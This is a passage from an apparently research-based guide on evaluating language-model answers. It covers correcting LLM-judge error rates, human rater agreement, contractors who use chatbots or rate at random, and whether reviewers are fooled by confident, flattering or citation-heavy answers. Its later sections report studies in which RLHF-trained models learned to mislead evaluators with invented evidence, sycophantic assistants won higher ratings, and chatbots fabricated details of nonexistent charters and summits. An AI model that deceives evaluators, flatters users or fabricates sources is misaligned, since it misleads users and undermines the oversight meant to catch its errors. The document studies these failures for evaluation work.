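*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines two ways the correction can go wrong. The first occurs when the judge is too inaccurate. If its sensitivity were 0.55 and its specificity 0.50, the formula's denominator would be 0.05, and a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate would move the estimate by 20 points. The formula can even give impossible answers, such as the negative fault rate that the shop's judge would produce at a flagged rate of 4%.

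In the second, a team measures the judge's error rates on one system and reuses them for another. Suppose a new version of the refund assistant replaces "within five working days" with vaguer promises such as "you'll have it before you know it", and the judge catches only half of them. If the true rate is still 9.3%, the judge will flag about 9.2% of replies. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give an estimate of 5.6%, and the shop would wrongly conclude that the assistant had improved.

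Fiedler found a real case of this in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Two judges were much better at telling correct biology answers from incorrect ones when the answers came from Qwen 2.5 than from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations, a large enough difference between models made the corrected comparison worse than the judge's raw scores.

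The assumption is easy to make because checking it requires more labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, measured on pairs of comments that included AI reviews. The researchers applied the same figures to pairs of human reviews and acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether the figures held there.

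Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a labelled sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version with separate labels for each model performed better. But Lee and colleagues point out that this approach can give wrong estimates if faults are more or less common in the sample than in ordinary use. The manager deliberately included many faulty replies in her 180. She flagged 40 and the judge flagged 39, so the simple version of the method would raise the shop's 12% to about 12.6%, when the true rate is probably nearer 9%. To use the method, she would need to label a random sample from each version of the assistant.

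### Shared faults and favoured styles

Critics object that a judge may have the same faults as the model it judges. If both have learned from shop websites that refunds take five working days, the assistant may invent that promise and the judge may not flag it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between a judge and another model isn't independent verification, because the two may have been trained on the same material or in similar ways.

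Judges also favour certain answers for reasons unrelated to quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists biases that earlier studies have found, including biases related to an answer's position, length and emotional tone, and a preference for the judge's own writing. This preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that separates self-preference from real differences in quality by using tasks with verifiable answers.

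*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how a panel of other judges ranks it. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias. Hiding which model wrote each answer did almost nothing to prevent it, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the models were identified.

Supporters of model judges reply that people have biases too, such as Chatbot Arena voters' preference for long answers, and that a team can correct a model's biases more cheaply. The team can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. It can also choose a judge from a different company than the assistant's model, or average the results of several judges.

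Averaging model judges' scores doesn't remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Length contributes to wordiness, but people seem to allow more for whether the extra words are needed. A panel of such judges could agree that a refund reply is too wordy when it is longer only because it mentions the receipt. The team would need human labels to discover this mistake.

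### When the human labels are wrong

A check of a model judge against people is only as reliable as the people's labels, and human raters often disagree. If the returns manager would contradict a third of her own verdicts a month later, a model that matches her perfectly also reproduces her mistakes. OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1 against doctors on HealthBench has the same weakness.

One reply is to improve the labels first. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* tells teams to have experts label the same answers and to revise the rubric until the experts' kappa reaches at least 0.61, before using the majority verdict as the standard for the judge. Husain's single expert avoids disagreement, but both a single expert and a majority can still overlook faults.

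Another response is to have someone re-examine the disagreements, since the judge may be right. Thakur and colleagues asked an independent person to re-rate 537 pairs of sentences and passages. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original raters (kappa 0.07). Both figures are low, so the result is stronger evidence against the original labels than for the judge. The refund shop could ask a second employee to review the 15 replies on which the manager and the judge disagreed, without saying who gave which verdict. It should add some replies on which they agreed, because the manager and the judge could both have missed the same invented promise.

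## Who the raters are and how far they agree

Every method described so far depends on people's ratings, even model judging, which needs human labels to test the judge. So it matters who the raters are, whether they do the work themselves, and how often another rater would agree. When two raters disagree about a reply, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from it.

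### Rating answers to real ChatGPT users

OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real conversations with ChatGPT and judge its answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes the work, based on leaked documents and an interview with someone who handles the prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, then summarises what the user seems to want and rates and critiques a set of answers.

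The summary is useful because raters can interpret the same request differently. If a widow writes 300 words about the funeral and mentions the coat only at the end, one rater might summarise her message as a request for a refund and another as a request for reassurance. They would then prefer different replies. A team that keeps the summaries can see whether raters disagreed about the request or only about the replies.

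One of the guides for contractors defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent and is helpful, accurate, clear, natural and "appropriately warm". A single contractor therefore judges relevance, accuracy and tone on any subject that comes up. The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

Contractors don't see usernames, but the dashboard sometimes shows a summary of what the user has asked before and where they may live. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details from conversations, but acknowledges that it misses some and can also remove too much, which could leave a rater without a fact they need to judge the answer.

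### Raters who use AI or don't try

The following week, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said they saw colleagues using AI "all the time". Another admitted using it, saying they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. None of these accounts gives a rate, so the share of raters who use AI this way could be small or large.

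Some contractors check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many em dashes and very fast completion. They are told to judge the overall pattern, to avoid AI-detection software because it is considered unreliable, and not to tell suspects what gave them away. Most of these signs appear in written comments, so a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a minute and clicks on its choice would be much harder to catch.

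The best-known estimate of AI use among crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, comes from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 44 workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues found a rate of about 30% on a summarising task. They roughly halved it by asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste. Both studies involved writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort, so they don't show how many people use one to choose a score. Chatbots have become much more common since 2023, so the rate could now be higher.

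A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

A few raters who answer carelessly or in bad faith may not change which of two systems wins a comparison. Suppose careful raters prefer system A to system B 70% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 68%. If one in ten deliberately picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 66%.

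Even a small share of careless ratings can noticeably lower measured agreement. Suppose two careful raters reach a kappa of 0.80 on a yes-or-no question, and half the answers deserve a "yes". If one rating in ten is random, both ratings of an answer will be careful only 81% of the time, and kappa will fall to about 0.65. Careless rating harms the results most when only one person rates each answer, because a random rating then becomes the final result for that answer.

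Raters who use AI can instead raise kappa, because two raters who copy their verdicts from the same chatbot will agree closely. If the team then uses their labels to test a model judge, the judge may look excellent because it agrees with another model. Mixing in answers with known faults will expose raters who choose at random, but not a rater whose chatbot finds the faults. The shop could have staff label a small sample together in one room, without a chatbot, and check whether the contractors' labels differ from theirs.

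### Experts, generalists, crowd workers and users

Google had two groups of raters judge different qualities of its Fitbit assistant. Winslow and colleagues had 18 generalists, aged 20 to 40 and with at least a bachelor's degree, judge helpfulness, relevance, personalisation and some aspects of accuracy. One question was whether the tone suited the message. Fifteen physicians and scientists judged safety and whether statements agreed with medical consensus. The researchers reasoned that generalists resemble users, but that only specialists can foresee medical harm.

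This division is sensible, but Winslow and colleagues report no test in which both groups answered the same questions, so their results don't show what either group would have missed. A cardiologist may also have had little more to go on than an informed generalist when judging some claims. Google told its clinicians to look for evidence from health organisations, but many general claims about wellness and fitness had no corresponding guideline.

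Direct comparisons give better evidence for using experts. In Freitag and colleagues' study, professional translators' ratings overturned some of a competition's rankings. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked crowd workers and English teachers to rate stories. The teachers rated stories by people differently from stories by a model, but the crowd workers did not, despite strict screening. The crowd workers did better when they saw a human's story and a model's side by side, so part of their difficulty was probably not knowing what standard to apply.

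The stories came from much weaker models than today's, and crowd workers may do badly because they rush rather than because they lack ability. The reason makes little difference to a team deciding whether to trust a batch of ratings. Kumar and colleagues found that crowd workers were also less reliable than a language model at judging empathy, which requires no professional qualification.

The right expert is sometimes a native speaker, with or without a degree. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) tested whether models invent Persian idioms and proverbs. One model produced "The teacher's beating is better than the father's love", but the real saying has "strictness" instead of "beating". Hosseini and colleagues relied on native speakers because many of the false idioms resembled real ones too closely for other people to tell them apart.

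Users notice problems that hired raters would miss. Winslow and colleagues collected 383 survey responses, 20 diaries and 30 interviews from the roughly 13,300 people who tried an early version of Google's Fitbit assistant. Some complained that answers were obvious or repeated what the app already showed them, and others said they didn't know what to ask. Raters given prepared questions can't discover the second problem, and they can't easily tell what a particular user already knows. But users are much less able to spot false statements, as the GOV.UK pilots showed.

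The refund shop needs several of these people. The returns manager can judge whether the reply leaves out the receipt, and someone in accounts can check the payment date. Customers, especially bereaved ones, are better placed to judge the condolences.

### Why agreement on hallucination varies

Published figures for agreement on hallucination range from nearly perfect to mediocre. Alansari and colleagues report that two annotators checked Arabic answers from 17 models against verified answers. In *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025), two qualified lawyers checked models' summaries of laws in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026), two annotators looked for unsupported claims in summaries of financial documents.

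| Source | What the raters checked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues | Answers, using verified answers | 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model |
| Li and Liu | Sums of money, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 0.88 |
| Li and Liu | Figures without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 0.66 |
| Curran and colleagues | Summaries of laws that the raters had to look up | 0.66 |
| Li and Liu | Claims without figures, such as "maintained stable debt levels" | 0.45 |

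Part of the difference probably comes from whether the raters had the verified answer. One of the Arabic questions asks when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered "1945", which is the right year, but according to the verified answer he graduated from the University of Damascus. A rater who has that answer can see that the model accepted a false premise, while a rater without it might look up the year, find that it matches and pass the answer.

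The lawyers in Curran and colleagues' study had no verified answers to check against, so they had to find each law online, read it and rate the summary as accurate, a minor hallucination or a major one. An accurate summary was right in "all essential respects", and a minor hallucination in "most" of them. In one case, the model correctly wrote that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but cited the wrong subsection. The lawyers' guidelines treat this as minor, but another lawyer could reasonably call it major, since a tenant who quotes the wrong subsection may lose the argument. Curran and colleagues don't break down the disagreements by type, so they may have been mostly about severity rather than about whether a summary was wrong.

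Raters usually agree less when categories are finer. Alansari and colleagues also describe a second set of Arabic answers, on which kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the detailed type. A team that only needs to decide whether to block a refund reply can leave the detailed types out of its rubric.

Li and Liu give the clearest evidence that agreement depends on how explicit a claim is, because the same two raters judged all three kinds of claim in the same summaries. The raters agreed perfectly about sums of money when the source contained no amounts, since any amount in the summary had to be invented. They disagreed more with real company filings, where they had to match figures in the summary to those in the source. For claims such as "remained stable", they had to decide whether the summary paraphrased the source or added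 to it.

Some of the disagreement was simply over how to count faults. When a summary contained "USD 3.3 billion", one annotator might count "3.3 billion" as a second fault and the other might not. One more sentence in the guidelines would have settled this. The sample was also small, at 50 outputs per model, so the three kappa values are rough.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest another reason for disagreement, which is that better models make subtler mistakes. They asked six models for Persian equivalents of English idioms, and two native speakers labelled each answer as correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or a hallucination. These are the results for a strong model and a weak one:

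| Model | Answers judged to be hallucinations | Raters agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

The raters agreed more often about the weak model, Qwen3, than about GPT-4.1, which fits the idea that subtle errors cause more disagreement, but kappa was lower for Qwen3. Nearly all of Qwen3's answers were hallucinations, so two raters could agree almost 90% of the time by assigning labels at random at their usual rates. For GPT-4.1, chance agreement was only about 50%. The other four models don't follow a clear pattern either. The raters agreed least about DeepSeek-V3, which hallucinated in 62% of its answers. The idea is plausible, but the financial study supports it better than this one does. A team comparing raters across models should report percentage agreement, kappa, and how common each label was.

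### Agreement on tone and relevance

Agreement scores for tone and for facts overlap. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed more about whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) than the financial annotators did about figures without a currency, but much less about whether it showed understanding (0.29).

How much raters have to infer is therefore a better guide to how well they will agree than the name of the quality they are rating. For example, any rater can see whether a refund reply mentions the customer's husband, but judging whether the mention sounds sincere requires imagining what the customer is feeling.

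Comparable figures for relevance are harder to find, because many studies combine relevance with helpfulness or overall quality. The three people who used the *CheckEval* checklist to judge whether summaries were relevant reached a kappa of 0.53. Older evidence comes from search engine evaluation, where assessors decide whether a document is relevant to a query. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, compared judgements by different assessors. When at least one of two assessors called a document relevant, both did so only 42% to 49% of the time.

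Even so, the search systems ranked in almost the same order whichever assessor's judgements were used. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. Individual disagreements largely cancelled out across many queries. Like the diabetes clinicians' scores, these judgements were more reliable for comparing systems than for judging single items.

Rewording rating scales as yes-or-no questions may improve agreement less than supporters of checklists hope. Winslow and colleagues found a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 for yes-or-no questions and 0.21 for rating scales. Both figures are low, and the difference was not statistically significant. Raters answering a yes-or-no question about sincerity must still decide for themselves what counts as sincere.

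### Agreement after discussion

Raters who talk through their disagreements usually agree more afterwards. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of why language models make mistakes, two annotators looked at diagrams of which words had influenced a model's error and chose one of three labels for how well the diagrams explained it. They agreed on 47% of 19 errors from a programming test. After discussing what the labels meant, they agreed on 88% of 34 cases.

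Tan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 47% of the programming errors before a discussion and 88% after it. For errors from a test of instruction-following, they agreed on 71% of cases before the discussion, but Tan and colleagues report no later figure. The samples are small, and the annotators were classifying diagrams instead of rating answers, but the improvement on the programming errors is large enough to suggest that much of the early disagreement was about what the labels meant.

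The annotators may also have been following each other. The case numbers suggest that the 34 later cases were new to them, so they probably weren't just repeating verdicts they had already agreed on. But they could have learned the same wrong rule. Tan and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels, so we can't tell from the study whether the discussion made the annotators more accurate.

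Raters who took Google's practice tests may have become better at recognising a helpful answer, or only at predicting what Google considers helpful. If Google's sample labels were wrong, more practice would lead more raters to repeat the mistake.

Suppose the shop's three raters discuss the sentence "You'll have your money back before you know it." Two think it is a promise the policy doesn't support. The third, the returns manager, calls it a pleasantry, and the other two, who work for her, change their minds. All three now agree, but a customer who is short of money may still take the sentence as a promise.

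The shop can reduce this pressure by having everyone record a verdict and a reason before the discussion, and by having the manager speak last. It should keep the first verdicts, then have the raters separately judge new replies, some of which contain verifiable faults, such as a wrong deadline. If the raters agree more and also catch more of these faults, the discussion has probably made them more accurate.

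There is no such check for tone. The closest substitute is to see whether the scores the raters agreed on predict customers' reactions better than their first scores did. If they don't, the raters may only have adopted the taste of whoever argued best.

### When other researchers repeat the evaluation

High agreement within one study doesn't show that a different team with different raters would get the same result. In the ReproHum project, many research groups set out to test whether published human evaluations of language systems give the same results when repeated.

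The project had trouble finding experiments to repeat. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report that only 13% of the papers they examined were practical enough to repeat and had enough obtainable information. Many authors didn't answer requests for missing details. All but one of the experiments they chose had flaws that made repeating them questionable. The organisers therefore changed their plan, first correcting and standardising each experiment and then asking two groups to run it.

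In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) report that they eventually found flaws in every experiment they selected. Some researchers loaded the wrong systems' outputs, some excluded participants without a rule decided in advance, and some published numbers that didn't match their data. Kappa would not necessarily reveal any of these mistakes, because raters can agree perfectly about outputs from the wrong system.

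In *How Reproducible Is Best-Worst Scaling for Human Evaluation?*, Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023) repeated a study in which people compared computer-written sports reports and picked the best and worst. The new raters ranked first the system that had come last in the original study. A company relying on the original study could therefore have rejected the system that the second group liked best.

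ReproHum's researchers often summarise the difference between two runs with a coefficient of variation. They first shift the scale so that its lowest score is zero. For two results, their version of the coefficient is then almost exactly the gap between the results divided by their average. If a system averages 4.0 on a 1-to-5 scale in the first run and 3.6 in the second, the shifted scores are 3.0 and 2.6, and the coefficient is 0.4 / 2.8, or about 14%.

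Readers need to see this number alongside the ranking. A stricter second group of raters could lower every system's score by 0.4 without changing which system is best, but even small shifts in scores change the conclusion if two systems swap places.

The project studied academic papers, mostly about older systems, and doesn't show how often a company's own evaluations would fail. It does suggest an inexpensive test, in which the shop could give its rubric and 50 replies to someone who didn't help write the rubric and let them run the evaluation without help. If they have to ask what "supported" means or can't tell which version of the assistant wrote the replies, there is a problem in the shop's instructions or records.

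### When disagreement is worth keeping

Winslow and colleagues write that raters may disagree because of bias, unclear criteria, a subjective task, or unusual cases nobody planned for. A team should try to correct bias and unclear criteria. When the task is subjective, the raters may all be doing their job well, and averaging their ratings can hide what they found.

Suppose a shop asks 100 people to rate a very warm condolence message from 1 to 5. Eighty have never lost a partner and give it an average of 4.5. Twenty are widowed, find it intrusive and give it an average of 2. The overall average is 4.0, so the message looks like a success. But if nine out of ten customers who receive it are bereaved, a better estimate of the average customer rating is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4.5, or 2.25, and the shop would reach the opposite decision from the same ratings.

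The choice of raters can therefore decide the result. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit. Its system predicts how individual raters would judge an online comment, and lets a developer decide which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions. Practitioners who chose their own juries changed 14% of the system's classifications. The right jury for a condolence message would be mostly people who have been bereaved.

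Treating disagreement as a valuable perspective makes it too easy to excuse poor work, because a rater who clicks at random will also disagree with everyone else. The shop can distinguish random clicking from real differences of opinion by showing raters some of the same messages a few weeks later. If the widowed raters again find the warm message intrusive, the difference is probably real. If each rater's scores change as much between sessions as scores differ between raters, the disagreement is mostly noise.

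A more practical objection is that the shop has to choose a default message, and an engineer can't work out what to write from a report that readers are divided. The shop could average the ratings, weighted by who receives the message, but this may still favour a wording that most people love and a few find deeply hurtful. It could instead rule out any message that a particular group rates below 3, then choose the best of those left. That might be a single sentence of sympathy followed by clear instructions, even if it is nobody's favourite.

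The shop shouldn't extend this tolerance to facts. If 60 out of 100 raters believe the policy promises payment in five days when it doesn't, they are wrong, though the shop has learned something about how people read the policy.

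## Whether reviewers see through fluent, confident or flattering answers

When 60 out of 100 raters believe a payment date that isn't in the policy, the wording of the reply may be part of the reason. "The money will be in your account in five working days" sounds as if someone looked it up. "The policy doesn't say how long payment takes" sounds less helpful, although it is the only grounded reply of the two. If a confident tone leads raters to rate the invented date as well grounded, they can agree closely and all be wrong. Kappa won't detect this error because it measures only agreement.

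Researchers have tested whether fluent, confident or flattering answers mislead reviewers by varying the style of answers, or by training models to win people's approval, and then comparing reviewers' verdicts with more reliable ones. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Studies from 2025 and 2026 focus more on flattery and on answers with plausible citations.

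### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for seven kinds of error.

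A change of manner could also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers carefully checked some of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about manner | 4.3% | 20.3% |
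| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found faults in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, while the crowd workers found faults in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. A company relying on the crowd workers would have concluded that a more assertive tone made its model more accurate. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

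The researchers knew what they were testing and, judging by their percentages, checked only 48 to 59 answers in each row, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller. The crowd workers' pay suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, which left little time to check Wikipedia. They may have missed errors mostly because they relied on tone instead of checking. In an earlier round, crowd workers' agreement on factual errors, corrected for chance, was 0.64, a level that Hosking and colleagues call good and that would have reassured most teams.

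Complicated language had much less effect. The crowd workers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and in 4.4% of answers full of technical terms.

### Training a model to win approval

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which software learns to predict how people would judge answers, and its predictions serve as scores in training. If those people often mistake a well-argued answer for a correct one, the training will reward well-argued answers even when they are wrong.

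In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed 35 experienced readers a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's answer with its argument for it. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a separate task, 10 students with programming experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

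The table shows how often people approved wrong answers from each model before and after training, using only questions that both versions got wrong:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Answers like those that win votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions about a passage | Arguments like those that convinced people with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
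| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people's approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. After the training based on convincing arguments, readers with two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

After the training, the models also defended their wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Before it, their arguments sometimes contradicted themselves or cited nonsense. One model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's faulty programs were more tangled, so students found them hard to read and relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed.

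When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the training rewarded rather than training in general. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, which used customers' thumbs-up ratings in training, is a later case of the same risk.

The models in these experiments were small, and today's models are right much more often. A team reviewing a current model will see fewer wrong answers, but the experiments give no reason to expect the remaining ones to be easier to spot.

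### Flattering answers

People might choose a flattering answer because they don't notice that it is false, or because they enjoy hearing that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people notice. For each of 266 misconceptions, five crowd workers without internet access judged two replies to someone who believed it. One reply agreed convincingly, while the other corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong.

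The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers made the test difficult by picking the most appealing of 4,096 attempts for each agreeable reply. The workers also didn't hold the misconceptions, so preferring the correction couldn't hurt their pride.

Sharma and colleagues ran the same comparison on the software that Anthropic used to predict people's preferences when it trained Claude 2. The software chose the agreeable reply over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable reply 45% of the time. These percentages describe software trained partly on human choices, not people, but they suggest that honest replies compete better when they include an explanation. For example, "The policy doesn't give a payment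 date, but the accounts team can tell you" should do better than "I don't know".

A newer analysis suggests that people generally have only a weak preference for answers that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade how much the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The model's grades matched human ones on about 92% of test items. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable.

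The preference was often strongest when the user was right, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters were ordinary visitors choosing an answer they liked, while Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of people's values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences in the judges and their task help explain the gap. A team therefore can't assume its own raters resist flattery because another group did.

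People seem more susceptible when the answer is about them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. People rated the flattering assistant's answers 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. It also left them more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. An experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts showed the same pattern, whether the assistant wrote like a person or like a machine. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

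Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. One version was to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it, while staying respectful. Another was to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy. They first tested the versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it out of 5:

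| | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after pressure from the user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

People rated the version that put accuracy first lower for respect than the version told to agree (3.66 compared with 4.47), and lower for satisfaction than the version with no special instructions (3.76 compared with 4.41). Ratings of the other two versions did not differ significantly, although one of them gave in to falsehoods far more often.

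These results don't show that people knowingly preferred falsehoods, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the accuracy figures came from a separate test. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the assistant expressed it. A company should still be wary of treating high satisfaction as evidence that its assistant will stand by a correct answer.

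### Inventions behind good references

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how citations can fail to make fabrications easier to catch, even though a reviewer can open the source. Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and two others analysed their judgements.

The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. For example, Gemini answered a question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words, and Mistral's Le Chat answered it in 386. The analysts found that Gemini's extra length and references didn't make its answer correspondingly better, but could easily make it look more authoritative.

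In the final round, the researchers asked about things that don't exist. When they asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Le Chat described the charter's contents and gave May 2025 as its adoption date. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected. Gemini also described the topics and outcomes of an imaginary summit in Brussels. It cited credible pages about those topics, but none about the summit. A reviewer who only checked that the links led to respectable websites would have passed the answer.

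The study shows that experienced academics who were looking for errors could miss a fabrication, but it can't show how often people do, because it had only three evaluators, all members of the research team. Oliveira and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that longer answers increased people's trust even when the answers were less accurate.

The evaluators also had trouble judging each quality separately. They sometimes marked an answer down for correctness when their comments were about its lack of detail, or treated an out-of-date answer as incorrect. The researchers simplified the forms after each round, but the evaluators still interpreted the same answers differently.

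### How one score pulls on another

The halo effect can work in either direction. A kind opening can make a reviewer think a refund reply is more accurate, and "Great news" can make a reviewer doubt a correct deadline.

Hosking and colleagues found evidence that one fault in an answer can lead people to report others. They showed crowd workers some answers that a model had written for a different request. The swap makes an answer irrelevant but no less accurate, as when an accurate recipe for sloe gin appears under a question about mending a bicycle. The workers rightly marked such answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a bad first impression and then expected to find other faults.

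The most detailed recent measurements come from model judges. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, start with texts that people have already scored for several qualities. To apply their method to groundedness, a team would take refund replies that people had given the same groundedness score and divide them into two groups. In the matched group, the replies' scores for tone and other qualities are about as good as their groundedness scores. In the mismatched group, they are much better or worse. A judge that scores groundedness independently should do about equally well on both. If a warm tone raises its groundedness scores, it will do worse on the mismatched group. The measure, which they call CorrGap, is the size of the difference:

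CorrGap = | correlation with human scores, matched group − correlation with human scores, mismatched group |

Correlations are expressed as percentages, so a correlation of 0.50 in one group and 0.30 in the other gives a CorrGap of 20. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had the best overall results, averaged a CorrGap of 20.3 on news summaries, and the difference was statistically significant for all four qualities. On chat replies, it averaged 9.0, and the difference was significant for only one of the four qualities. Every model tested had a significant difference on at least one task.

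This is evidence about models, with people's scores as the standard. Li and Chaturvedi checked whether the human scores might have the same problem, and concluded that a halo effect was less likely because human raters agreed with one another about equally well in both groups. But that doesn't rule it out, because if a warm tone raised every rater's groundedness score by one point, the raters would agree just as well as before.

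### When style deserves to count

Defenders of preference ratings object that users care about tone, so a rater who prefers a kinder reply may be judging it correctly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* provides some evidence for this view from a three-week study of 1,364 people, some of whom regularly discussed personal matters with an AI.

A 2026 paper reports that people who used a sycophantic version of an AI model were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. Feeling understood explained 59% of the difference in this inclination between users of the sycophantic version and users of a neutral one, while greater certainty in their own views did not explain it. People who want to feel understood aren't necessarily wrong about the facts.

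Whether an effect of style is a bias depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a widow prefers the refund reply that opens with condolences, a tone score should reflect her preference, and so should an overall preference score. But the condolences shouldn't raise the groundedness score, because they have no bearing on what the policy says. Arena's correction for style can't distinguish between these effects.

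Confidence is harder to judge because readers use it to decide how far to rely on a statement. A confident tone helps if the shop does pay in five days but does harm if the assistant invented the date, so raters can't judge it well until someone has checked the facts.

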